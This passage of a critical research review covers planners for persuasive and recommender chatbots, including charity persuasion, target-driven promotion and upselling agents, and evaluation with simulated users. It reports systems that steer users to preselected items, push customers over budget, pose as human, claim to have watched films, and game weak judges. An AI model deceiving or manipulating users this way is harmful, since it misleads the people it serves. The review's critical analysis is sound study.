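The trial with people used the 36-second setting. Crowdworkers in the United States, who knew they were talking to a chatbot, held a conversation and then rated it. GDP-Zero received 40 ratings, ChatGPT without search received 35, and RAP, an older system whose rules come from expert knowledge, received 36.

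| Rating from 1 to 5 | GDP-Zero | ChatGPT | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 4.38 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Increased my intention to donate | 4.30 | 3.77 | 4.08 |
| Manipulative | 2.29 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

The groups were small, and opinions on manipulation varied widely, with standard deviations above 1.3. Calculated from the printed means and deviations, a 95% interval for the gap between GDP-Zero and ChatGPT on that question runs from about 0.05 to 1.3 points. For "convincing", the interval just includes zero. The paper marks both results as significant at the 1% level, which looks too strong given these intervals, and it doesn't name the test. The gap between GDP-Zero and RAP on manipulation could easily be due to chance.

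If the difference is real, it probably reflects timing and tone. GDP-Zero asked for a donation less often than ChatGPT in the first five turns and more often after that. It also split its appeals between logic and emotion, while ChatGPT relied mainly on emotion. People notice when they are asked for money too early and may well call it manipulative.

A rating like this measures how the conversation felt to the person. Influence that bypasses someone's judgement often works because they don't notice it, so a skilled manipulator could score as low as an honest fundraiser. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to check whether the chatbot's claims were true and whether people still agreed with their decision later. Yu and colleagues warn that GDP-Zero works for any goal, including scams.

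### Keeping a record of what the user wants

GDP-Zero only has to estimate whether the donor is closer to saying yes. A recommender also has to work out what the user wants, which gets harder as the transcript grows. Zhang and colleagues measured how often recommenders chose wrongly between asking and recommending. They counted a turn as wrong if the system asked a question when its search results already contained a suitable film, or recommended a film when they didn't. Tree search alone didn't solve this problem. The adapted SAPIENT had an error rate of 0.443, and T-EPL, a tree-search planner originally built to lead users to a target item, had one of 0.469, compared with 0.561 for ChatCRS, which doesn't use tree search.

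DREAMS reduced the rate to 0.289. Each node of its tree stores the user's likes and dislikes, what is still unknown, and what the user has corrected. If a user says they aren't a big fan of Spike Lee's style, a language model records this as "director: dislike Spike Lee", and the entry stays however long the conversation gets.

The search then chooses among six moves: asking about genre, asking about actors, asking about directors, reflecting on why the user rejected a film, recommending a film, and explaining one it has already recommended. A language model gives each move a probability, and the search drops any move given zero. It simulates the rest with the same UCT rule as SAPIENT. The final choice combines each move's share of the visits with the model's original probability, so a few unlucky simulations can't completely override it.

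In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for "thrilling actions" and a good laugh, is offered a thriller, and says she doesn't like thrillers. ChatCRS then recommends *Thomas and the Magic Railroad*. The model inside DREAMS also gives recommending a higher probability (0.44) than asking about genre (0.35). In the simulations, however, the average reward is −4.6 for recommending and 10.2 for asking, so DREAMS asks whether she means action films or something closer to thrillers and crime. She says action, and it suggests *Men in Black*. Asking received two-thirds of the search's visits and recommending one-third, which could mean as few as three simulations.

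Once DREAMS decides to recommend, a separate step turns the record into a search query. The language model summarises the preferences from the whole conversation and proposes several ways to rewrite them, for example by removing small talk or turning a casual remark into a firm condition. The system runs each query and keeps the one whose top films best match the recorded preferences. Without this step, it would search with the raw conversation, and a mention of Spike Lee could bring up his films whether or not she likes them.

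The reward for each simulated turn has four parts:

$$r_t = \lambda_1 e_t + \lambda_2 f_t + \lambda_3 u_t - \lambda_4 k_t$$

Here $e_t$ rewards filling a gap in the record, $f_t$ rewards finding films that fit the user's profile, $u_t$ reflects her reaction, and $k_t$ penalizes long or repetitive conversations. The $\lambda$ values weight these terms. A simulation that ends in acceptance receives an additional bonus. Unlike GDP-Zero's estimate, this reward depends partly on whether the item suits the user, so persuading her to accept a film that doesn't suit her earns less than finding one that does.

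But the planner can measure that fit only if it has a profile to compare with. Zhang and colleagues call this the simulator's "ground-truth" profile and also describe it as hidden. If it is the test user's actual profile, the planner has access to the answer. Elsewhere they write that the simulated user inside the search starts from the system's own record, which would make the test fair. With a real customer, the planner can use only the system's record, so the reward is only as good as the system's guess about her.

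DREAMS's success rate was 12 points higher than its best rival's on ReDial, but its lead was smaller on OpenDialKG, a second set of conversations. There it succeeded in 63.9% of film conversations, against 56.7% for its best rival, and 59.4% of book conversations, against 56.3%. The book test had 160 conversations, so DREAMS led by five conversations. ChatCRS was also slightly better than DREAMS at choosing when to recommend films on OpenDialKG.

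On ReDial, the system's success rate fell from 56% to 48.7% without the query step, and to 42.7% when the language model chose moves directly from the record instead of searching over them. With the record but no search over either moves or queries, the rate was only 36%. So the record helps little unless the system uses it to compare what might happen next. Running out of memory in long conversations doesn't fully explain the problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash can read a million tokens (word fragments) at once, but a recommender that used it with the plain transcript succeeded only 34.7% of the time.

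Sixty crowdworkers also talked to DREAMS and three rival systems, and DREAMS did best on every measure. The crowdworkers were acting out preferences the researchers had given them, so the study can't show that people liked the films DREAMS recommended. It does support the claim that DREAMS can find a film that fits a description in ordinary language.

### What a longer look ahead costs

DREAMS searches while the user waits. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of simulations and how many turns ahead each one ran, and measured how often the top-ranked film was right.

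| Simulations | Turns ahead | Seconds per reply | Right film ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 42% |
| 3 | 3 | 23 | 49% |
| 5 | 3 | 34 | 58% |
| 10 | 3 | 75 | 60% |

ChatCRS, which does not search, scored 42% in eight seconds, better than a shallow search. The scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests a test of about 45 conversations, and neighbouring rows differ by only one to four conversations. The trend is fairly clear up to five simulations, but doubling that number adds another 41 seconds and barely improves the score.

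A variant of DREAMS saves time by searching in advance. It stores the results of searches with 50 simulated users. In a new conversation, it looks up one success and one failure from similar situations, and the language model uses them as a guide when choosing its move. This takes nine seconds and scores 47%.

*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes DPDP, a system that searches only when the next move is uncertain. A small trained network normally picks the move based on the conversation so far. If its two most likely moves have similar probabilities, the system switches to a search like GDP-Zero's. In the paper's simulations, a turn takes three calls to the large language model without search and up to 30 with it. The network also supplies the probabilities for the search, which saves further calls.

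On CIMA, a set of tutoring conversations, DPDP succeeded with 94.7% of simulated students using only the network, 97.4% using only search, and 98.2% when it searched on half the turns. The search depended heavily on the quality of the network's proposals, and succeeded only 75.2% of the time when He and colleagues had ChatGPT supply the probabilities instead. A tutor often has only one sensible next move, such as confirming a correct answer, and ten simulations may not find it without a good first guess.

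More search didn't always give a better result for the person the system represented. In a bargaining task, DPDP played a buyer. Its network alone closed 74.5% of deals and search alone closed 97.3%, but the average benefit to the buyer fell from 0.41 to 0.27, where 0 means paying the seller's target price, 1 means paying the buyer's own target, and a failed deal counts as 0. Among completed deals, the average benefit fell by about half, from 0.55 to 0.28. If the seller wants $100 and the buyer hopes to pay $60, that would raise the average price from about $78 to $89. He and colleagues think search leads to more concessions because it stops as soon as the benefit passes a set threshold. A planner is built to reach whatever its designers count as success, which here included mediocre deals.

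On emotional support, using search alone raised DPDP's success rate from 90.0% to 99.2%, with conversations lasting just over two turns. He et al. call this "clearly unrealistic". The language model used to judge progress sometimes marked the patient's problem as solved too early.

The slow part of all these searches is writing out imaginary conversations. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, SCOPE, that skips this step. SCOPE converts the conversation into a vector that represents its meaning. Two small networks learn from a large collection of past chats. One learns how the vector tends to change from turn to turn, and the other learns what reward to expect at each point. A language model still suggests several replies, but the tree search that compares them works entirely with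 vectors.

SCOPE earned more reward with one second of planning than an ordinary search did with 70. Looking further ahead helped, up to about four turns. Chen and colleagues tested SCOPE on 100 opening messages, with a language model as the user, and used two rewards: low harmfulness and the length of the user's replies. They chose reply length as a sign of engagement and noted that many providers charge by the token. However, a user may write more because she is interested or because the chatbot has misunderstood her, and the planner gets the same reward either way. SCOPE's plans are also harder to inspect than GDP-Zero's, because SCOPE simulates future turns as lists of numbers, while GDP-Zero simulates conversations that an auditor could read.

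*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tree with nested rollouts. Its planner, NRPA-GD, gives every move a weight and simulates whole conversations, choosing each move with a probability proportional to the exponential of its weight. After each conversation, it raises the weights of the moves in the best conversation so far and lowers the others. With five equally likely moves and a step size of 1, one update raises the probability of a move that occurs once in the best conversation from 20% to about 40%. Level 1 simulates up to ten conversations. Level 2 repeats level 1 up to ten times, carrying what it has learned into the next repeat.

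On the charity task, with ChatGPT again as the judge, level 1 beat unplanned replies in 68.6% of comparisons and took 239 seconds, while GDP-Zero beat them in 58.7% and took 636 seconds. Level 2 reached 77.5% but took 1,039 seconds. Nested rollouts therefore use computing time better than GDP-Zero's search, but at these speeds they are still far too slow for a live chat.

They also bring back the problem of the odd reply, because NRPA-GD learns from the single best version of a conversation, whereas GDP-Zero averages over several. Suppose a move persuades one person in ten. In ten simulated conversations that use it, there is a 65% chance of at least one success, and the planner will then favour the move even though it usually fails. The method has worked well on routing problems and puzzles, where the same moves always lead to the same result, but people can respond differently to the same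 move.

With simulated users, NRPA-GD succeeded 100% of the time in tutoring, emotional support and bargaining. In tutoring it needed an average of 1.08 turns, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters did about as well, so the tutoring test is too easy to distinguish better planners from worse ones.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UP-NRPA*, made the simulated users harder to persuade. They created 300 users with different personalities and decision-making styles. In the charity and bargaining tasks, these users also resist, for example by doubting the charity, stalling, or refusing without a reason. The planner runs its simulations with a profile of the user it is talking to. With GPT-4o mini, level 1 persuaded 75% of simulated donors with five simulations and 97.5% with 20, and level 2 persuaded all of them.

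A language model told to resist probably gives in after a few good arguments, so persuading it doesn't show that a chatbot could persuade every reluctant person to donate. A real system would also have to guess the user's personality, which Wang and colleagues give to UP-NRPA. Their results do suggest that a planner can tailor its approach to a personality without retraining, if it has the right information.

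*Reinforced Strategy Optimization for Conversational Recommender Systems via Network-of-Experts* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes RSO, a system that plans without search at run time. Each turn, a small language model chooses one of 13 strategies, such as asking for an opinion, citing facts or complimenting the user's taste. One module works out the user's preferences, another looks up facts about the items, and a larger model writes the reply. The small model learns first from examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which another language model scores each turn for the user's overall experience. Choosing a strategy takes a single pass through the small model, but the system can't simulate an unfamiliar situation before it answers.

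The list of strategies matters as much as the method that chooses from it. RSO's list includes "personal experience", which means sharing "your own experience related to the recommended item", and "self modeling", which means describing one's own positive reaction to it. A program has not watched the film it recommends, so these accounts would be false. Yu and colleagues removed the equivalent strategies from GDP-Zero because they considered them unsuitable for a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues kept them, so their system can learn to choose a false personal story whenever it raises the score.

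## How are chatbots trained to lead a user to a preselected item?

In target-driven recommendation, the designer chooses the item to recommend before the conversation begins, and the system plans the steps that lead to it. *Reinforced Target-driven Conversational Promotion* (Dao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the target item is the film *Kung Fu Panda 3*. The bot greets a retired man, asks how he is, and then brings up the singer Jay Chou and his awards. The man says he likes Chou's songs best. The bot adds that Chou also acts, and the man says he hasn't seen any of his films. The bot then asks whether he would like to see *Kung Fu Panda 3*, starring Jay Chou. He asks if it's any good, the bot praises it, and he promises to watch it later.

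The bot had settled on the film in advance, so the man's remark about the songs only helped it decide how to lead him to it. Dao and colleagues say openly that their system "mimics a salesperson to nudge the users towards accepting a pre-given item". They hope it will raise sales and save on staff.

Each step in such a plan pairs a type of move with a topic. Here the plan is a greeting, then a chat about stars (Jay Chou), then a film recommendation (*Kung Fu Panda 3*), then a goodbye. The system has to choose the pairs and then put them into words.

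### Planning backwards from the target

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the task in *Follow Me*, built a planner called TCP. A neural network generates a path backward from the target to the current turn, and the system uses the last pair on the path to phrase its next line. If the target is the film *McDull, Prince de la Bun*, the path might lead back to the actor Andy Lau, and then to another film, *Running Out of Time*. Starting from the target ensures that the path connects to it.

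With TCP's plans, the language model GPT-2 named the target item 68.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% without them. The researchers used recorded conversations and checked whether the model named the item at the same turn as the human recommender. Because no user took part, the score measures only whether the system recommends the item at the expected turn, not whether anyone would accept it.

A path planned backwards from the target may fit poorly with what the user has just said. Wang, Lin and Li (2024), in *Target-constrained Bidirectional Planning for Generation of Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue*, therefore train two networks, one planning from the target back to the current turn and the other planning forwards. Training penalises disagreement between the two.

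All of these planners learn from example conversations, but few existing ones had a target. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Target-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems with Personalization*, used ChatGPT to write conversations that did. One copy played the system, a second played the user, and a third decided when to end the conversation. The resulting dataset, TopDial, contains about 18,000 conversations, which cost roughly three cents each.

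The system's prompt gives it a name and the role of an enthusiast, such as a film lover or a foodie. It instructs the system to open with a greeting, "avoid mentioning the target", steer the conversation toward the target step by step, and recommend it at the end. The system also receives the user's profile, including age, job and favourite films, but not the user's personality. The third copy ends the conversation once the user has accepted the target and the system has stopped leading for two rounds, or when the user explicitly rejects the target for the second time. Conversations are also limited to eight rounds.

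Training on TopDial worked well on a measure similar to the one used for TCP. Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, named the target at about the right turn in 85% of cases after training on TopDial, compared with 49% after training on the older conversations. Half of the test cases came from TopDial, which gave the model trained on it an advantage.

Wang and colleagues write in their ethics statement that their work doesn't force users to accept anything, that targets need regulation, and that someone could use such a system to pose as a human and mislead people. They recommend telling users that they are talking to a bot. But a model trained on their data learns to talk as if it were human. In one sample conversation, the system goes by the name Yuhang Wang and says it has seen the film *Parasite*, and the user thanks it for the chat with "another enthusiast".

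### Rewarding the recommendation

TCP learns by copying recorded plans. RTCP, which Dao and colleagues built for the Jay Chou task, adds reinforcement learning and combines the results of two planners.

The short-term planner predicts the next step from the conversation, the system's earlier steps and a set of facts about films and stars. It learns from recorded conversations and is there to keep the talk natural. The long-term planner is there to reach the target, and learns from this reward:

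$$r_t = \beta\, r_a + r_s$$

The target reward $r_a$ is 3 if the system recommends the target item at a turn $t$ within a set window, from $t_1$ to $t_2$, and 0 otherwise. The window discourages the system from recommending the item in its first line or chatting for too long beforehand.

The second part, $r_s$, rewards smooth changes of topic. It is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how realistic the sequence of steps so far is. Dao and colleagues trained the classifier on recorded sequences and on copies in which they had replaced some steps at random. Going from Jay Chou to a film with Jay Chou should score higher than going from the weather to the same film.

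The weight $\beta$ sets how much the target counts relative to smoothness. Dao and colleagues appear to use $\beta = 1$, so recommending the film inside the window adds as much reward as three perfectly smooth turns, on top of that turn's own smoothness score. A clumsy recommendation inside the window ($3 + 0.2$) therefore scores far higher than a smooth one that comes too late ($0 + 0.9$).

When the system talks to a user, a second weight, $\alpha$, mixes the probabilities from the two planners:

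$$P(a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{short}}(a_t) + \alpha\,P_{\text{long}}(a_t)$$

Suppose the short-term planner gives 0.7 to more talk about Jay Chou and 0.2 to recommending the film, while the long-term planner gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The weight on the long-term planner is $\alpha$, which Dao and colleagues set to 0.6 for one of their two datasets and 0.9 for the other. With $\alpha = 0.6$, talking scores 0.46 and recommending scores 0.44, so the bot keeps talking. With $\alpha = 0.9$, talking scores 0.34 and recommending scores 0.56, so it recommends the film. A company could therefore make the bot pushier by raising $\alpha$, with no new training.

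Neither the reward nor the long-term planner's state includes the user's reaction. The state consists only of the steps that the system has taken. If the man had said he couldn't stand cartoons, the long-term planner would have made the same choice. Only the short-term planner uses what he says, and with $\alpha = 0.9$ it has a tenth of the weight.

On DuRecDial, a collection of conversations about films, music, food and places to visit, RTCP recommended the target in 87.5% of conversations, compared with 75.4% for TCP and 86.9% for UNIMIND, the best earlier system. The long-term planner contributed little, since RTCP still reached 86.8% with $\alpha$ set to 0. On INSPIRED, a smaller collection about films, it raised success from 9.2% to 11.7%. Success was low there partly because INSPIRED has no topic labels, so RTCP could plan only the type of move.

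Two annotators also rated 20 conversations for "satisfaction" on a scale from 1 to 3. The label is misleading because the score measures how persuasively the system recommends the target. Under the instructions, a conversation gets 1 if the system never recommends the target, 2 if it does so without convincing reasons, and 3 if it also convinces the user with further justification. On DuRecDial, RTCP scored 2.55, while ChatGPT, which simply had the target in its prompt, scored 2.65.

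### Searching with a memory

RTCP picks each step without simulating how the user might reply. GDP-Zero, the planner from the charity experiments, does simulate replies, but it needs a new estimate from a language model at every point it explores. T-EPL, which Dao, Deng and colleagues (2024) present in *Experience as Source for Anticipation and Planning*, keeps GDP-Zero's tree search but takes the estimates from past conversations.

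The search needs a value for each state $s$ of the conversation, given the target item $v$. T-EPL bases it on the chance of success:

$$F(s,v) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid s,v)\, f(r)$$

The function $f$ maps the outcome $r$ to 1 for success and −1 for failure, so an 80% chance of success gives a value of 0.6.

Rollouts from $s$ could estimate that chance, but they are slow. T-EPL instead looks up the $k$ most similar states in its memory, where it already knows how each conversation went on, and averages their scores:

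$$F_M(s,v) \approx \sum_{s' \in M_k} P(s' \mid s,v)\, F(s',v)$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of retrieved states, and $P(s' \mid s,v)$ is a weight that grows with the similarity between a retrieved state and the current one. A language model turns each state into a vector, and the weight is proportional to the exponential of the two vectors' dot product. The formula is based on the assumption that similar conversations end in similar ways. If the memory has no record of a state with this target, that state's score is set to 0, halfway between success and failure.

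Suppose T-EPL retrieves three old states with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 1, 0.6 and −1. The estimate is 0.5 + 0.18 − 0.2 = 0.48, equivalent to a 74% chance of success.

To fill the memory, Dao and colleagues had RTCP's short-term planner talk to a simulated user many times. After each conversation, a language model answered five times whether the user was happy and willing to accept the target. The stored score is

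$$F(s',v') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} x_i + \lambda e^{-\ell/\tau}$$

Each $x_i$ is 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". The second term is a bonus for conversations that ended early, where $\ell$ is the number of turns left and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ set the size of the bonus. The "chance of success" in the first formula is therefore an average of a language model's verdicts plus this bonus.

At each turn of a real conversation, the search runs five simulations. It selects and extends branches much as SAPIENT's search does, with RTCP's planner proposing the new steps, such as a question about Jay Chou. It computes the new state's value from 20 similar states retrieved from memory, rather than from a rollout. It then passes that value back up the branch, where each earlier state keeps the highest value found below it instead of an average. After the last simulation, the system takes the first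 step of the branch with the highest value.

Keeping the maximum brings back the problem of the odd reply, since one unusually friendly simulated user can make a whole branch look good.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a film with good music, and the target is again *Kung Fu Panda 3*. The bot could talk about the horror director James Wan or the singer Leehom Wang, but both topics lead to other films and a refusal. Instead, it asks whether she likes Jay Chou, then recommends *Kung Fu Panda 3* because of his songs. The bot changes its reason for recommending the film to suit the user, so it told the retired man that Chou stars in it.

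Dao and colleagues ran the systems twice on every target in the test data, 376 from DuRecDial 2.0 (a later, bilingual version) and 55 from INSPIRED. Unlike the earlier papers, theirs reports separately how often the system named the target and how often the language-model judge found that the simulated user had accepted it. They point out that a bot repeating the film's name at every turn would score 100% on the first measure.

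| System | Named target, DuRecDial 2.0 | User accepted, DuRecDial 2.0 | Turns, DuRecDial 2.0 | User accepted, INSPIRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 74.2% | 67.9% | 7.1 | 16.8% |
| RTCP | 87.7% | 78.6% | 6.0 | 9.9% |
| T-EPL | 90.4% | 81.3% | 5.3 | 17.2% |

T-EPL beat TCP by less than one conversation out of 110 on INSPIRED, and beat RTCP by about 20 out of 752 on DuRecDial 2.0. When Dao and colleagues switched off the memory-based estimate, acceptance on DuRecDial 2.0 fell only from 81.3% to 80.1%. Removing the bonus for speed raised it to 83.7% and added hardly any turns.

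T-EPL's search takes about 51 seconds of computing per target on DuRecDial 2.0, compared with 91 for GDP-Zero and under 8 for RTCP. GDP-Zero was too slow to run on every target, so the comparison between the two tree searches covers only 20 targets. On those, T-EPL reached 83.3% acceptance, while GDP-Zero reached 82.5% in slightly fewer turns. T-EPL's main advantage over GDP-Zero is therefore that it takes less computing time.

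Two annotators compared 20 conversations from each system and judged which gave more convincing reasons to accept the target, a measure the researchers again called "satisfaction". They preferred T-EPL to RTCP by 38% of cases to 32%, and to GDP-Zero by 32% to 29%. With samples this small, these results are ties.

### Targets that users had already accepted

The success rates depend on how the researchers chose the targets. DuRecDial contains conversations between pairs of crowdworkers, in which one played a user with an assigned age and tastes and the other played a recommender with a set of facts about films, songs and so on. INSPIRED has 1,001 conversations about films. Neither collection came with preselected items, so for TCP, Wang and colleagues used the item that the user had accepted at the end of each DuRecDial conversation as the target. Dao and colleagues did the same with both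 collections for RTCP and T-EPL.

Every target is therefore an item that someone in that conversation had already accepted. A shop that wants to clear its stock of a slow-selling phone, by contrast, picks the phone before it knows who the customer will be. The experiments test whether a system can reach an item that suits the conversation, but not whether it can promote one the user would not want.

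T-EPL's simulated users don't fill this gap, since they have no tastes. They are prompted to look for an item, such as a film, and to answer in one short sentence. The prompt also includes a sample conversation in which the user hears about a film and says, "I must watch it." Such a user has little reason to refuse a recommendation. In one of the paper's conversations, T-EPL says that the actor Bo Huang has won an award for Best Actress. The user points out that he is a man, T-EPL recommends his film *The Island*, and the user accepts it straight away.

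So an acceptance rate of 81% is weak evidence both that these planners could push unwanted products on people and that they would leave an unwilling customer alone. Nothing in RTCP's reward would teach them to leave such a customer alone. Dao and colleagues raised the first point in 2023, when they listed among RTCP's limitations that users in these datasets are likely to accept whatever comes up at the end. They called for "hard target items" that need several rounds of promotion, but a year later T-EPL still used easy targets. The papers on TCP, RTCP and T-EPL have no ethics statement.

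TopDial comes closer to a hard case, because it draws its users' profiles at random. One simulated user, Qiling Sun, likes adventure films, and the target is *Life and Death Plunder*, a film about women's lives in modern Chinese cities. The system says it really enjoyed the film, and he changes the subject. The system then brings up the actress Xun Zhou and recommends the film again because she is in it. He says he isn't a big fan of hers. The system replies that she "delivers an outstanding performance as always" and asks if he wants to give it a try, and he declines. His tastes had no effect on what the system offered, and he had to refuse more than once. The paper doesn't report how often conversations like this one ended with the user accepting. To find out, researchers would have to test the same target on users who would like it and users who wouldn't, and compare the results.

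### What a prompt can do

Much of this training may now be unnecessary. *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (Li, Li and Kong, 2026) describes a small planner that predicts the steps for the next three or four turns at once. On DuRecDial 2.0, it missed the target 19.8% of the time. The same language model without the planner missed it 21.3% of the time, but missed slightly less often than the planner when the targets were new to it. Qwen-32B, a general language model with no training for the task, missed the target only 3.8% of the time when the target was included in its prompt.

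Li and colleagues argue that the large model does this by forcing the target on the user abruptly. Their evidence is that its replies share fewer words with the recorded ones. That could also mean that the model phrases things differently from the crowdworkers, so it doesn't prove abruptness. The low miss rate matters more for misuse, because it means a seller can get a chatbot to bring up a chosen product without a special planner or a training set. Li and colleagues end with a short warning about "political interference and abuse" and urge people to follow the law.

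### Selling by profile

A seller may care more about the price of the item a customer buys than about which item it is. *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents CSI, a shopping agent that tries to get customers to spend more than they had planned.

After each message, CSI updates a profile of the customer, identifies what is still missing, and chooses whether to ask, recommend or persuade. One strategy, "comparative persuasion", emphasizes the advantages that an item above the customer's budget has over a cheaper one. CSI chooses its type of argument based on the profile. In the paper's tests, customers who decide rationally responded best to facts, those who depend on others' opinions to social proof, and intuitive ones to appeals to feeling.

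The customers were language models with profiles that GPT-4 had inferred from real people's Amazon reviews. Each profile has general preferences, current needs, a reason to buy, a budget and a style of making decisions. Kim and colleagues count how many customers accept an item, and then compute a "sales win rate":

$$\text{SWR} = \frac{\text{accepted items above the customer's budget}}{\text{all accepted items}}$$

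A higher number counts as better. If 50 customers buy something and 40 of them go over budget, the rate is 0.8.

| | Accepted an item | Of those, over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, without profile | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| Clothing, with profile | 47.8% | 84.9% |
| Electronics, without profile | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Electronics, with profile | 50.3% | 79.1% |

In electronics, profiling customers made them no more likely to buy, so it didn't help CSI find products for people who would otherwise have bought nothing, but it did lead more customers to go over budget. Without a profile, about 25 out of 100 customers bought something within their budget and 25 went over it. With a profile, about 11 stayed within their budget and 40 went over.

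CSI can also store its successes, much as T-EPL does. Whenever a customer accepts an item above budget, CSI saves the customer's profile and what it said, and it looks up similar customers the next time it tries to persuade someone. This raised the sales win rate further, and storing the full wording worked better than storing only the type of argument.

These numbers have limitations. The budget is estimated from the prices of things the person had bought, so exceeding it isn't necessarily a mistake, and a more expensive jacket may be the better buy. Crowdworkers agreed with the simulated customers' decisions more than 90% of the time, but they judged only conversations in which the simulated customer had accepted something, and they weren't spending their own money. Only experiments with real buyers can show whether people are persuaded as easily as the simulated customers.

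Kim and colleagues don't discuss whether it is wrong to persuade someone to exceed their budget. Their ethics statement covers offensive and misleading text, data licences and the crowdworkers' pay of 15 cents per task.

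## How are these planners tested, and what do the tests miss?

These planners are almost always tested on programs that simulate users, so a reported success rate of 90% means little unless we know what makes the program accept a recommendation.

### Two kinds of simulated user

The older kind of simulated user follows fixed rules. In SAPIENT, for example, a simulated diner accepts only restaurants from a real person's record and gives up after 15 turns. Such a user can't be persuaded, so testing with it can't show whether a planner is pushy or misleading. It is also harder to please than a real person in one respect, because it rejects restaurants the person never visited but would have loved.

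The newer kind of simulated user is a language model with a persona. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, built an early one, iEvaLM, to fix a fault in the usual test of the time, which gave the system part of a recorded conversation and checked whether it recommended the same item as the record. In one conversation, a user asked for films for a night with friends. The recorded answer was *Black Panther*, so ChatGPT's ten suggestions, mostly comedies, scored zero. Clarifying questions also scored zero, and they made up 36 of the 100 failed replies that the researchers examined.

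iEvaLM lets the conversation continue. It tells a language model which films the user should end up with, and the model answers questions about them and reacts to each suggestion for up to five rounds. The measure is Recall@10, the share of target films that appear among the system's top ten. ChatGPT's score on ReDial rose from 17% with fixed transcripts to 44% in free conversation.

Most simulators still build the user around a target item. *Interplay* (2026) gives its simulated user a film history and the attributes of the target film. *Re2A* (2026), which recommends items in a visual scene, is tested with a simulated user who accepts only a hidden target item and allows up to 20 turns.

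### Success rate, average turns and hDCG

Du and colleagues use three measures common in this research, including success rate and average turns. Success rate here counts acceptances before the turn limit. Average turns is the mean length of all conversations, counting each failed one as the full limit.

Suppose four simulated diners talk to a restaurant guide. Three accept a recommendation, on turns 3, 5 and 8, and the fourth gives up after turn 15. The success rate is 3/4, or 75%, and the average conversation lasts (3 + 5 + 8 + 15)/4 = 7.75 turns. A second guide that satisfies all four diners on turn 8 has a success rate of 100%, but it scores slightly worse on average length, at 8 turns, even though it helped one more person.

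The third measure, hDCG (hierarchical discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit when the right item appears early in the conversation and high on the list. In the version that Deng and colleagues introduced with UNICORN, a success on turn $t$ with the right item in position $k$ earns

$$d(k)\,d(t) + \big(1 - d(k)\big)\,d(t+1), \qquad \text{where } d(n) = \frac{1}{\log_2(n+1)}$$

and a failure earns 0. The function $d$ shrinks as its input grows, so later turns and lower positions earn less. The right restaurant at the top of the list on turn 3 earns 0.5, and in tenth place it earns about 0.45. At the top of the list on turn 4 it earns about 0.43, so an earlier turn always beats a better position.

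### Users who know the answer

A simulated user who knows the target item can reveal it to the recommender. *Stop Playing the Guessing Game!* (2024) tested this by telling the simulator about only some of the items a user liked. With ChatGPT as the recommender, the system found 88% of the disclosed items and under 7% of the others. A recommender that had learned the person's taste should have done reasonably well on both. The paper's alternative, PEPPER, uses simulated users who have no target and discover their preferences as they talk. With them, ChatGPT found about 13% of the items in each group, far below the 88% it reached on disclosed items in the first test.

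Hiding the target's name solves only part of the problem. In CUP, the 2026 planner that searches during the conversation, Ling and colleagues use a filter to replace the target's name with a placeholder whenever the simulated user mentions it. But the simulator still has a list of the target's characteristics. When CUP asks a multiple-choice question, the simulator's prompt includes the correct option, and the model only has to put it into words. A user simulated this way never hesitates or needs the examples and explanations that helped people in the sweater study.

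Simulated users also agree too easily. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models playing users accept most film suggestions regardless of their stated tastes, while real users reject nearly half. This matters most for target-driven systems, because a planner with a fixed target only needs the user to accept one item, which may not suit them.

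### Simulated results and human results

Zhang and Balog's early study, *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation* (2020), compared three recommenders and found that results from simulated users could correlate highly with human assessments. Du and colleagues cite it to defend their own simulator.

Wang and colleagues also checked iEvaLM against people. Five annotators took the simulator's place in 100 conversations with each of four systems. The simulated and human users ranked the systems in the same order, and ChatGPT's Recall@10 was 46% with the simulator and 56% with the annotators. However, the annotators received the same instructions as the simulator, including the target films. The result therefore shows that a language model can play this part about as well as a person can, but not how people behave when they come with their own tastes and no target.

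A harder test gave a much worse result. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, analysed 467 conversations that real users had with nine film recommenders. Each user reported being satisfied or frustrated. The researchers ranked the systems by satisfaction and compared this ranking with others using Kendall's $\tau$:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

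A $\tau$ of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. For Recall@1 on recorded conversations, $\tau$ was 0.07. Recall@1 covered eight of the systems, which make 28 pairs, so its ranking agreed with the users' ranking on about 15 pairs and disagreed on 13.

The success rate did better, with $\tau$ = 0.67. Success here meant that a real person accepted a recommendation, not that the system found a preset target. Accepted recommendations per turn did slightly better (0.78), but with only nine systems, the difference comes from about two of the 36 pairs of systems. Counting acceptances is therefore a reasonable way to compare these systems when the users are real people.

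Bernard and Balog then replaced the people with simulators. Rankings from a language-model simulator correlated with real users' satisfaction at $\tau = 0.366$, and those from a rule-based one at $\tau = 0.143$. Even the higher figure overstates the agreement, because the language model correctly put the two ChatGPT-based systems at the top but did poorly on the other seven, where its published scores agree with the users' ranking on 9 pairs and disagree on 11. The rule-based simulator gave its highest score to the system that satisfied the fewest real users (under 2%).

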